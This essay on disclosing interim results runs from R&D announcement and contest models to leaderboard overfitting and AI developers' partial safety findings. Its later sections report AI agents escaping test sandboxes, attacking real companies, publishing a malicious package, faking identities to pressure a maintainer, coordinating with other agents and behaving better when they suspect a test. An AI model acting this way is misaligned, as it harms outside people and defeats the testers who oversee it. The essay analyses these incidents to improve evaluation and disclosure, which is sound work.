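Gill sets out the full model in a 2004 working paper. The leader has finished its research and knows the quality of its result, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It can abandon the project or pay a development cost c. If it pays, its product's value will be between x and 1, with an average of (1 + x)/2. If both firms finish, competition reduces what each earns to a fraction α of its product's value. If the leader publishes its result, a follower with a worse result closes a fraction s of the gap between them.

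A follower who is sure that the leader will continue invests only if α(1 + x)/2 is at least c, so its own x must be at least 2c/α − 1. With c = 0.6 and α = 0.8, that minimum is 0.5. A follower who hears nothing can't tell whether the leader has quit or is hiding a strong result. With s = 0.5, these two possibilities are equally likely when each firm responds as well as it can to the other, and the follower's minimum x falls to one third.

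| Leader's result | Chance that the follower quits after an announcement | Chance that the follower quits after silence | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 33% | Abandon the project |
| 0.4 | 50% | 33% | Continue and announce |
| 0.6 | 40% | 33% | Continue and announce |
| 0.9 | 10% | 33% | Continue in secret |

The leader announces results between one third and two thirds and hides anything better, because a very good result would help the follower too much. In this example, an announcement is therefore a sign of middling progress.

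The outcome depends on costs and competition. If the cost c is at most half of α, no announcement can make the follower drop out, so the leader keeps its results secret and both firms invest. If costs are very high, an announcement always deters the follower. If competition is strong and costs are moderate, the follower assumes the leader is going ahead even without an announcement, so the leader does not need to make one.

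The model assumes that the leader can prove what it has achieved, but firms that announce products often can't. Gill cites a count of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, of which 60% reached the market at least six months later and 22% at least a year later. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. If firms lose nothing by making false claims, those with poor results can also claim progress, so rivals should largely ignore such claims.

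Whether a firm announces progress may also depend on when it occurs. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) models a race in which firms are unsure whether the project is feasible. In that model, a firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early in the race and keeps it secret if it comes late.

### When a contest hides its winners

If nobody knows whether an invention is possible, a rival's failure is also informative. Someone offering a prize for it might therefore prefer to hide how the contestants are doing. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) shows that hiding successes and sharing the prize can produce an invention more often than announcing the first success and awarding that contestant the whole prize.

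Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 in a public, winner-takes-all contest with two rounds. There is a 50% chance that the invention is possible. If it is, a firm that spends 9 on a round has a 60% chance of succeeding in that round. Both firms work in the first round. If both fail, the chance that the invention is possible falls to 13.8%. A firm that succeeds in the second round can expect a prize of 70, since it may have to split the 100 with a rival that succeeds at the same time. Each firm's expected gain from a second round is 0.138 × 0.6 × 70 = 5.8, which is less than the cost of 9, so both stop.

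Now suppose the organiser reveals nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among all who succeed. A firm that has failed once doesn't know how its rival did, so it still puts the chance that the invention is possible at 28.6%. If it is possible, the rival has an 84% chance of succeeding over the two rounds, so the firm can expect a prize of 58 if it succeeds. Its expected gain from trying again is 0.286 × 0.6 × 58 = 9.9, so it carries on.

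| Contest | Chance that the invention is possible, after a failed first round | Expected prize for success | Expected gain from a second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, winner takes all | 13.8% | 70 | 5.8 |
| Public, equal shares | 13.8% | 70 | 5.8 |
| Hidden, winner takes all | 28.6% | 28 | 4.8 |
| Hidden, equal shares | 28.6% | 58 | 9.9 |

Neither secrecy nor sharing the prize helps on its own. With secrecy alone, a late winner collects the prize only if the rival has failed too, and with sharing alone, the firms still learn that both have failed. Making both changes raises the chance that somebody produces the invention from 42% to 48.7%.

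This improvement costs the firms an extra 12.6 on average, partly for work that continues after the other firm has succeeded. If society bears those costs, the hidden contest is worthwhile only when the invention is worth more than about 188, nearly twice the prize.

The public contest is best again if everybody already knows the invention is possible, or if the firms use unrelated approaches, so that neither can learn from the other's failure. In Halac and colleagues' full model with two firms, the hidden contest is better if a firm would keep working for half the prize even if it knew that its rival had already succeeded; otherwise the public one is.

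Companies in an open market have no organiser to impose secrecy or divide the prize. They can also see and copy each other's methods, which this model leaves out. An experiment on TopCoder, a programming contest platform, tested the effect of such copying by having some participants disclose solutions during the contest and others only at the end. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, early disclosure efficiently steered participants towards improving existing solutions but narrowed the range of approaches they tried. Early disclosure is therefore probably more useful when a good approach is already known.

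### Racing and safety

Announcements may also affect how much risk developers take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, winning depends more on skill than on lowering safety. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

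Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1, the leader runs a 10% risk of disaster if it is 0.9 ahead and a 90% risk if it is 0.1 ahead.

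The formulas for two teams give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity e | Importance of capability µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, because the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But a team cannot easily avoid learning its own capability, so announcements mainly affect whether it also knows its rivals'. That change, from the fourth column to the fifth, barely affects the risk in the first row, doubles it in the second and lowers it in the third. Publishing progress can therefore make the race safer when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage.

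Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply similar reasoning to states developing a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. States compete less when they learn that the gap between them is wide, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn that it is narrow.

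A leader can also share discoveries as part of an agreement. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard sometimes promises not to pursue a risky technology in return for other technical discoveries from the leader. The exchange gives the laggard a reason to keep its promise, which it would lack if the leader simply announced its progress.

All of these results are theoretical and depend on a trade-off between safety and speed. If customers or regulators reject unsafe products, a team gains little by skipping precautions, and news of a rival's progress should affect safety much less.

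### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This solved one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at the rival AI company Anthropic, had been pursuing the same approach. They disagree with OpenAI about what it learned from their unpublished progress.

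Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* gives both accounts. Buckmaster says the pair proved blowup under smooth forcing for the simpler Euler equations on 15 August. He says he heard through Alpöge on 3 September that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, which almost nobody else was using. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and says the company did not answer when he asked whether its model had trained on them. He also alleges that OpenAI proposed terms under which Alpöge would not be an author. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and he called for an independent investigation.

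OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved Millennium problems. According to Smithsonian magazine, the company said it realised only later that the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. About 10,000 AI agents then worked for 88 hours. OpenAI denies that any employee or agent saw the pair's work before its release, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The company credited the pair's result on the Euler equations and said it had offered to publish jointly.

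In both accounts, a rumour of success came before OpenAI's effort. It is harder to establish whether the method also leaked. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A similar approach therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI saw the drafts, but so few people were following it that Buckmaster's suspicion was understandable.

The case resembles the low-cost version of Gill's model, in which news of progress cannot deter a rival but may help it. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, which few mathematicians could raise but a large AI company can easily spend. The leader then does best to keep its progress secret. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly warned that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve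 this famous math problem* adds that such a sprint might be reasonable between two rich companies but breaks the norms of academic mathematics, which depend on people sharing unfinished work.

### Fitting the answers to a scoreboard

Machine learning competitions publish interim results by design. Competitors receive test questions without the answers and submit predictions, and a public scoreboard shows how accurate each submission is. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so a competitor who submits often enough can fit predictions to those answers without learning anything about the problem. Kaggle, the best-known host, uses only part of the test set for the public scoreboard and ranks competitors at the end on the rest.

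*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to do this. Suppose the public scoreboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no answers. A competitor submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each set kept is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines those small advantages. The table gives approximate scores for this method and for the best single set of random guesses. True accuracy on new questions is 50% throughout.

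| Submissions | Best single set of guesses | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |

The error from picking the luckiest guess grows very slowly, but the error from the vote grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of answers. Rounding the scores a little doesn't prevent this.

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it clearly improves on the competitor's previous best. It measures loss, here the share of wrong answers, so lower is better:

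1. Choose a fixed step η, and start with a best loss of infinity.
2. Calculate the loss of each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If the new loss is below the best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

The published loss can fall only about 1/η times, however many submissions a competitor makes. This limits the number of different sequences of feedback the competitor can receive, and so limits how far later submissions can adapt to the hidden answers. After k submissions, the probability that the published best differs from the true best by more than ε + η is at most

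exp{−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4k/η) + 1}.

The first term shrinks the risk as the number of answers grows, and the second accounts for all possible sequences of feedback. With a suitable step, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, but halving it takes roughly eight times as many answers. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoreboard can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k/n).

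The guarantee is loose in practice. With 4,000 answers and 1,000 submissions, the formula does not guarantee an error below 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. The algorithm did much better in tests. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the step automatically from the variability of the scores, and the voting attack gained no more than the luckiest random guess would. When they applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the rankings barely changed.

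The drawback of this protection is that competitors get no feedback on small improvements, much as coarse adaptation rules make trials somewhat less efficient. The Ladder also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of answers needed rises roughly M-fold if a competitor has M accounts.

### Do competitors overfit in practice?

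Real competitors seem to do far less damage than the voting attack could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes similar evidence from ImageNet, a widely reused set of labelled images. When researchers tested models on newly collected images, their ranking remained remarkably consistent with the old one.

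One possible reason is that most competitors use the scoreboard only to check whether they have beaten their own best score. Blum and Hardt point out that these competitors are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Another possible reason is that many tasks have more than two possible answers, which makes the hidden answers harder to infer. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes an attack whose gain shrinks in proportion to the number of possible answers.

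Kaggle limits how often people may submit. It also bases the final ranking on separate data, so competitors gain nothing by fitting the public answers. The Kaggle evidence is therefore a poor guide to scoreboards where a high public score is the goal.

Chatbot Arena is a scoreboard of that kind. Visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous AI models, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough for a model to win 64% of votes against an otherwise equal rival.

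Luck alone probably cannot explain a gain that large. With 1,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of ten identical models would score about 17 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points requires either very few votes or real differences between the versions. To the extent that the differences are real, the company has found a better model and deserves its score. But "better" here means that the site's visitors prefer it, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may overfit their models to the formats and subjects popular there.

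*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested the practice on the live site and found that a company could gain an advantage by submitting several versions of a model, even when they were identical or nearly so. The site's operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that one developer's choice to run more tests did not mean the site was treating the others unfairly.

That reply addresses who may run private tests, but equal access would not remove the bias. If every company published the best of its ten scores, all the published scores would be too high, and those based on the fewest votes would be the most inflated. The site could correct this by scoring each company's chosen version only on votes cast after the choice.

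## When AI developers announce partial safety test findings

AI developers also announce safety findings about their models, often before they have finished testing. They test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for alignment failures, where a model doesn't act as its developer intended. A reassuring early finding may lead testers to search less thoroughly, and an alarming one may lead rivals or governments to act on a result that later changes. AI researchers rarely call this operational bias, so the parallels with clinical trials below are inferences from similarities between the two fields, except where a source makes the comparison.

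### How a safety finding can be partial

Outside testers often work on a snapshot, a copy of a model saved before its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that it examined a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 alongside two released models. If a developer keeps training a model after the snapshot, the released version may behave better or worse than the one tested.

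Outside tests can also be short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 as preliminary because it had little time and used only simple tools. Short tests tend to understate what a model can do. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research in which raising the cap on computing power changed the difficulty of the tasks AI agents could solve.

A developer usually publishes a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards, on the day it releases the model. At that point, there may be test records that no one has read. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real computer systems during a test, and Anthropic didn't find out until August, long after releasing the finished model.

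A clinical trial's protocol specifies when data collection ends, so everyone knows which results are interim. An AI developer can always add another safety test, so a finding is partial only relative to a testing plan, and few developers publish their plans.

If a model misbehaves in none of 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and it takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1%. AISI has released a tool that saves computing power by stopping a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping for precision is safer than stopping on a good score, but it needs care when misbehaviour is rare. The usual standard error of an observed rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero, so a rule that relied on this formula alone would stop after only a few clean runs.

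### Anthropic's changing account

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began to search its own test records on 23 July, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests the same day, identified three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July.

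The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped when it identified its target as real.

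In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been working from false information. It was also somewhat encouraged by the research model, its most recent, but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic withdrew much of this in its assessment of 9 September.

| | Account of 30 July | Account of 9 September |
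|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Test records searched | 141,006 | about 481 million |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Main explanation | Misconfigured tests | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, in tests that were also misconfigured |
| The research model that stopped | A hopeful sign | Possibly luck, since it continued in most reruns |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic gave the first search to an AI agent for speed and that the search missed the fourth incident, so the July account did not include it.

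Researchers reached the new explanation by restarting a model from a chosen point in the record and editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The July account had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

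Most of the facts published in July held up, though one incident was missing. The explanation, which was the part most favourable to Anthropic, did not hold up. The company may well have believed it, but a developer with a week to explain its own model's behaviour has an obvious reason to find an innocent explanation persuasive. The research model was observed stopping in only one run. Even a model that stops in just one run out of five has a 20% chance of stopping in the only run a company sees.

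On 31 August, while the analysis was still under way, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes to the company's safeguards. This carried little risk, because better monitoring and properly isolated tests would help under either explanation.

### The UK institute's test

UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. On 4 August, AISI's *Incident Report* described 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

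According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten bad runs only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The nine runs therefore provide less information than nine independent runs would.

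In August, AISI said it did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that caveat the same day, along with a statement from Anthropic that it was starting its own inquiry. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts that AISI first worked on the security of its tests, and that the fuller analyses came out together on 23 October.

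Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had simply been mistaken. They took a summary of the run from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it about the target. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 30%.

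Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models the team compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question, since the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's separate replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

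AISI had nothing to withdraw in October because its August report made no firm claim about whether the agent believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic had made such a claim and had to take it back. Both organisations had published about a week after they discovered the problem, so speed alone does not explain why only Anthropic had to correct itself. AISI's report had offered explanations too, including the agent's persistence, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, and open internet access. Caution was also easier for AISI because it was describing another organisation's model. In LIGHT, the obesity drug trial, the damage likewise came from a claim based on too little data.

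### What others did next

Anthropic's search is the clearest case of one disclosure leading to another, because the company said an earlier disclosure had prompted it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among those that reported incidents over the following months. Some may have searched because others had. But developers were running similar tests on similarly capable models at about the same time, so several might have found problems anyway.

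Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta's case began with a testing error that gave a model internet access. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in the article that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. Martin thought the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

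AISI began to require a reason for internet access in its tests instead of granting it by default. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Record wrote that the summer's announcements had worried policymakers and raised questions about disclosure standards. According to Forkast, a US lawmaker said AISI's report made a proposed AI Kill Switch Act more urgent.

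### Selection and slackening

A developer could mislead without saying anything false by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, and the developer tests five equally good snapshots 100 times each. The lowest of the five rates will be 2.6% on average, about half the true rate. The private tests on Chatbot Arena show that companies have done this with performance scores. Comparable evidence for safety tests is lacking, partly because only the developer knows how many versions it tried. The 2026 disclosures embarrassed the companies that made them, which suggests that these companies were not publishing only flattering results, though they could still have interpreted the bad results favourably.

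There is better evidence that testers relax after reassuring experience. AISI wrote that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as the models improved. It had also received a warning from an earlier case, which UK AISI published on 21 July, of a model whose test was accidentally impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. Four days after that publication, the runs behind the July incident were producing unsanctioned actions, again with open internet access and, in some of them, a misconfigured task. However, the reassurance came from AISI's own experience, so the incident shows that testing can become less careful but not that publishing findings makes this worse.

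Bad results prompt developers to look further. Anthropic's search grew more than three thousandfold after its first findings. Scrutinizing bad results more closely than good ones is itself a bias. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs and the developer tests it in batches of 20. A single batch has a 36% chance of showing no misbehavior. If the developer blames each failed batch on a faulty set-up and runs up to three batches, the chance of getting a clean one to publish rises to 74%.

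### Tuning, rivals and governments

Developers build tests from the failures they find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that the company creates after a failure and uses to compare successive models. Anthropic likewise added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. This is sensible, but scores on such tests can improve faster than behaviour. Training may remove a fault only from familiar situations, which could make up 80% of a test. If the model still misbehaves in 20% of unfamiliar situations, it will fail only 4% of the test.

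Anthropic has fairly good evidence on this point. It found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation held out of training, which serves the same purpose as Kaggle's hidden answers. The risk was familiar by then, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. A developer can tune to its own unpublished tests as easily as to published ones, so publication mainly lets its competitors tune to them too.

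The race models in the previous section suggest that news of a rival's weak safety results could speed up or slow down a release, but there is little direct evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after AISI's unfavourable report on GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Nobody outside the company knows when it would have released the model without AISI's report, so the timing is not evidence that the report sped up or delayed the release.

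Governments can act fast. In June the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them by the end of the month. Kumari gives national security as the reason, and the controls came before the incident reports, so they are not an example of a government misled by a partial finding. But a government could be misled this way. If it had drafted a law in August from Anthropic's first account, the law would have dealt with misconfigured tests and ignored the models' reasoning.

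### Does publication teach models to recognise tests?

Models increasingly notice that someone may be testing them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model was not necessarily sure it was being evaluated, but the trend worries evaluators. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

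The effect on a test depends on how the model behaves in each state. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, misbehaves at rate g when it does and at rate b when it does not, then

measured rate = r × g + (1 − r) × b.

With r = 0.96, b = 10% and g = 0, the measured rate is 0.4%, or one run in 250. If g is larger than b, the test overstates the danger instead.

There is evidence that a model's beliefs about being tested can make it look either safer or less safe than it is in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which suspect an alignment test generally refrain from attacking, and think this may explain part of the improvement in the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Believing that the setting is a harmless simulation has the opposite effect. In Anthropic's replications, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, and only after stating that their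 surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 took harmful actions in 80% of runs. OpenAI reports that models which often reason about what a test is measuring heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. So the kind of test a model thinks it is taking seems to matter more than whether it recognises a test at all. OpenAI also found that models with better scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat useful for comparing models.

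Publishing test findings could plausibly help later models recognise tests, since they learn from text on the internet and Anthropic has published the whole record of Mythos 5's PyPI attack. But models can recognise tests without this help. In an experiment that AISI described in April, an agent inside one of its test environments identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures. OpenAI says models can also recognise tests from inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to test something.

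None of this research measures how much publishing test scenarios helps models recognise them, but a randomised experiment could. Researchers would write pairs of equally realistic scenarios, publish one of each pair at random, and test the next generation of models on both. If those models recognised 60% of the published scenarios and 50% of the others, publication would account for the difference of 10 percentage points. Keeping test scenarios private is an easy precaution, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

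Recognition resembles a failure of blinding, as when a patient can tell from side effects which pill is the real one. It differs from operational bias, in which people react to results. Recognition also affects which findings reach the public. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the outcome. UK AISI had earlier reported more reassuring results, but warned that the models might have behaved well because they recognised the tests. If the newest models recognise tests most, comparisons will tend to omit or qualify results for the models that people most want to know about.

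### Where the comparison with trials fails

Early publication threatens the evidence about an existing AI model much less than it threatens a clinical trial. News can change what patients and doctors do, and nobody could rerun the first quarter of LIGHT. A model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) does not change when someone publishes results, so researchers can put it back in the same situation as often as they like. Anthropic and AISI replaced a mistaken or incomplete first account this way within three months. Early publication may still affect how people build and test the next model.

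The July incident involved the real internet, but the replays used simulated responses, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the replay results carry over.

Most safety findings also lack a control group. When a developer reports that a model misbehaved in some percentage of runs, readers have nothing to compare the figure with. Researchers can get a comparison by rerunning the same situation with a different model, or by rerunning the same model with one piece of evidence changed. This gives AI testers an advantage over trialists, who observe each patient once.

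A large clinical trial usually has an independent monitoring committee, whereas an AI developer pays for the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results and decides on release. AISI provides some outside scrutiny, but its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. If a developer does not disclose a bad result, it may be the only party that knows about it.

The people at risk also differ. Trial participants have consented, but the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package had not. The first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

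### The case for publishing at once

These differences make a strong case for publishing safety findings as soon as they exist. The best evidence is the timing. Anthropic knew on 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, nearly all by the same model, took place between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic notified Irregular, the partner that had built its tests, on 27 July and the public on 30 July, and neither organisation mentioned a warning to AISI in between in its first account. A message on 24 July to everyone testing the model might have prevented the attempt on the open-source project.

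It might also have changed nothing. AISI had left internet access open after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and a private message would have worked as well as a public one. But a public notice also reaches people whom the developer can't identify. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third affected company when it published, and any number of people might have run a package on a public registry.

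Publishing findings can also prompt other organizations to look for problems of their own. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's report and eventually found an incident that went back to January. AISI took 87 days from discovery to full analysis. If OpenAI had waited that long to report, Anthropic might have kept running misconfigured tests into October.

Waiting for complete results also lets the developer control the timing of disclosure. Safety testing has no natural end, so a company allowed to withhold its findings until testing is complete can withhold them for as long as it likes. Secrecy works in clinical trials because the people who hold the interim results have nothing to gain from withholding them, whereas an AI developer would have a motive to withhold its own. Lilford and colleagues objected to withholding interim data from patients who had consented to a trial,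 and their objection is stronger when the people at risk have never heard of the test.

Publishing early findings also makes mistakes in them easier to find and correct. Anthropic published the PyPI record so that others could build on its analysis. It has also agreed to an investigation by METR, which may see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information.

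A developer can publish what happened before it publishes an explanation or technical details, and the objections to early disclosure apply mainly to the explanation and the details. The usual objection is that people keep believing the first account they hear. Anthropic took 41 days to replace its July explanation, and in the meantime outlets such as Forkast repeated the view that the failure was closer to an operational one. Details of an attack can also help attackers. The case for openness is weaker for scores from an unfinished evaluation of an unreleased model, because nobody is exposed to that model yet and an early score could influence the rest of the testing.

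### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. A US federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

| | Around release | After an incident |
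|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Full safety report to the EU's AI Office by release, or an interim report first and the full one within 15 business days | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California SB 53 | Public report, which for large developers summarises assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside testers | Report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
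| US framework | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | No public requirement |

The European code allows findings to be reported to the AI Office in stages and sets deadlines for them. The first report on a cyberattack involving a model is due within five days. Signatories have to publish summaries of their safety reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

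California also keeps incident reports confidential, but from 2027 it will publish anonymised annual summaries. Its narrow definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers outside a test designed to provoke deception. Anthropic's July incidents probably did not meet this definition, so the company seems to have disclosed more than the state required. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect most honest first explanations.

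The US framework is harder to describe. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release its details. A Lawfare article in October argued that the framework and the June export controls together amount to a licensing system in practice. A developer that shares findings with the government before release may therefore not learn the consequences until after it has done so.

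### Rules that could reduce the damage

Reporting standards are the easiest improvement to make. McCaslin and colleagues published one, STREAM, in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it report which version of a model they tested, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities and how certain the scores are. They also report what result would have changed their conclusion and how long staff had to consider the results before release. These details would reveal most of the ways a finding can be partial. But STREAM is voluntary, and no reporting standard can reveal a test that the developer leaves out.

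If developers had to register their test plans in advance, as drug companies register trials, a company that tested five snapshots could not quietly report only the best one. Each plan would name the snapshots, the number of runs and the score that counts as a failure. Neither the European code nor SB 53 requires a public register of planned tests. Registration is difficult because testers learn as they go. Anthropic had never thought to test an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so no plan would have included one. Dated amendments would let testers add such a test while showing readers that it came later. Developers can also learn from a registered plan exactly what to train a model for, which is a reason to register some scenarios in sealed form.

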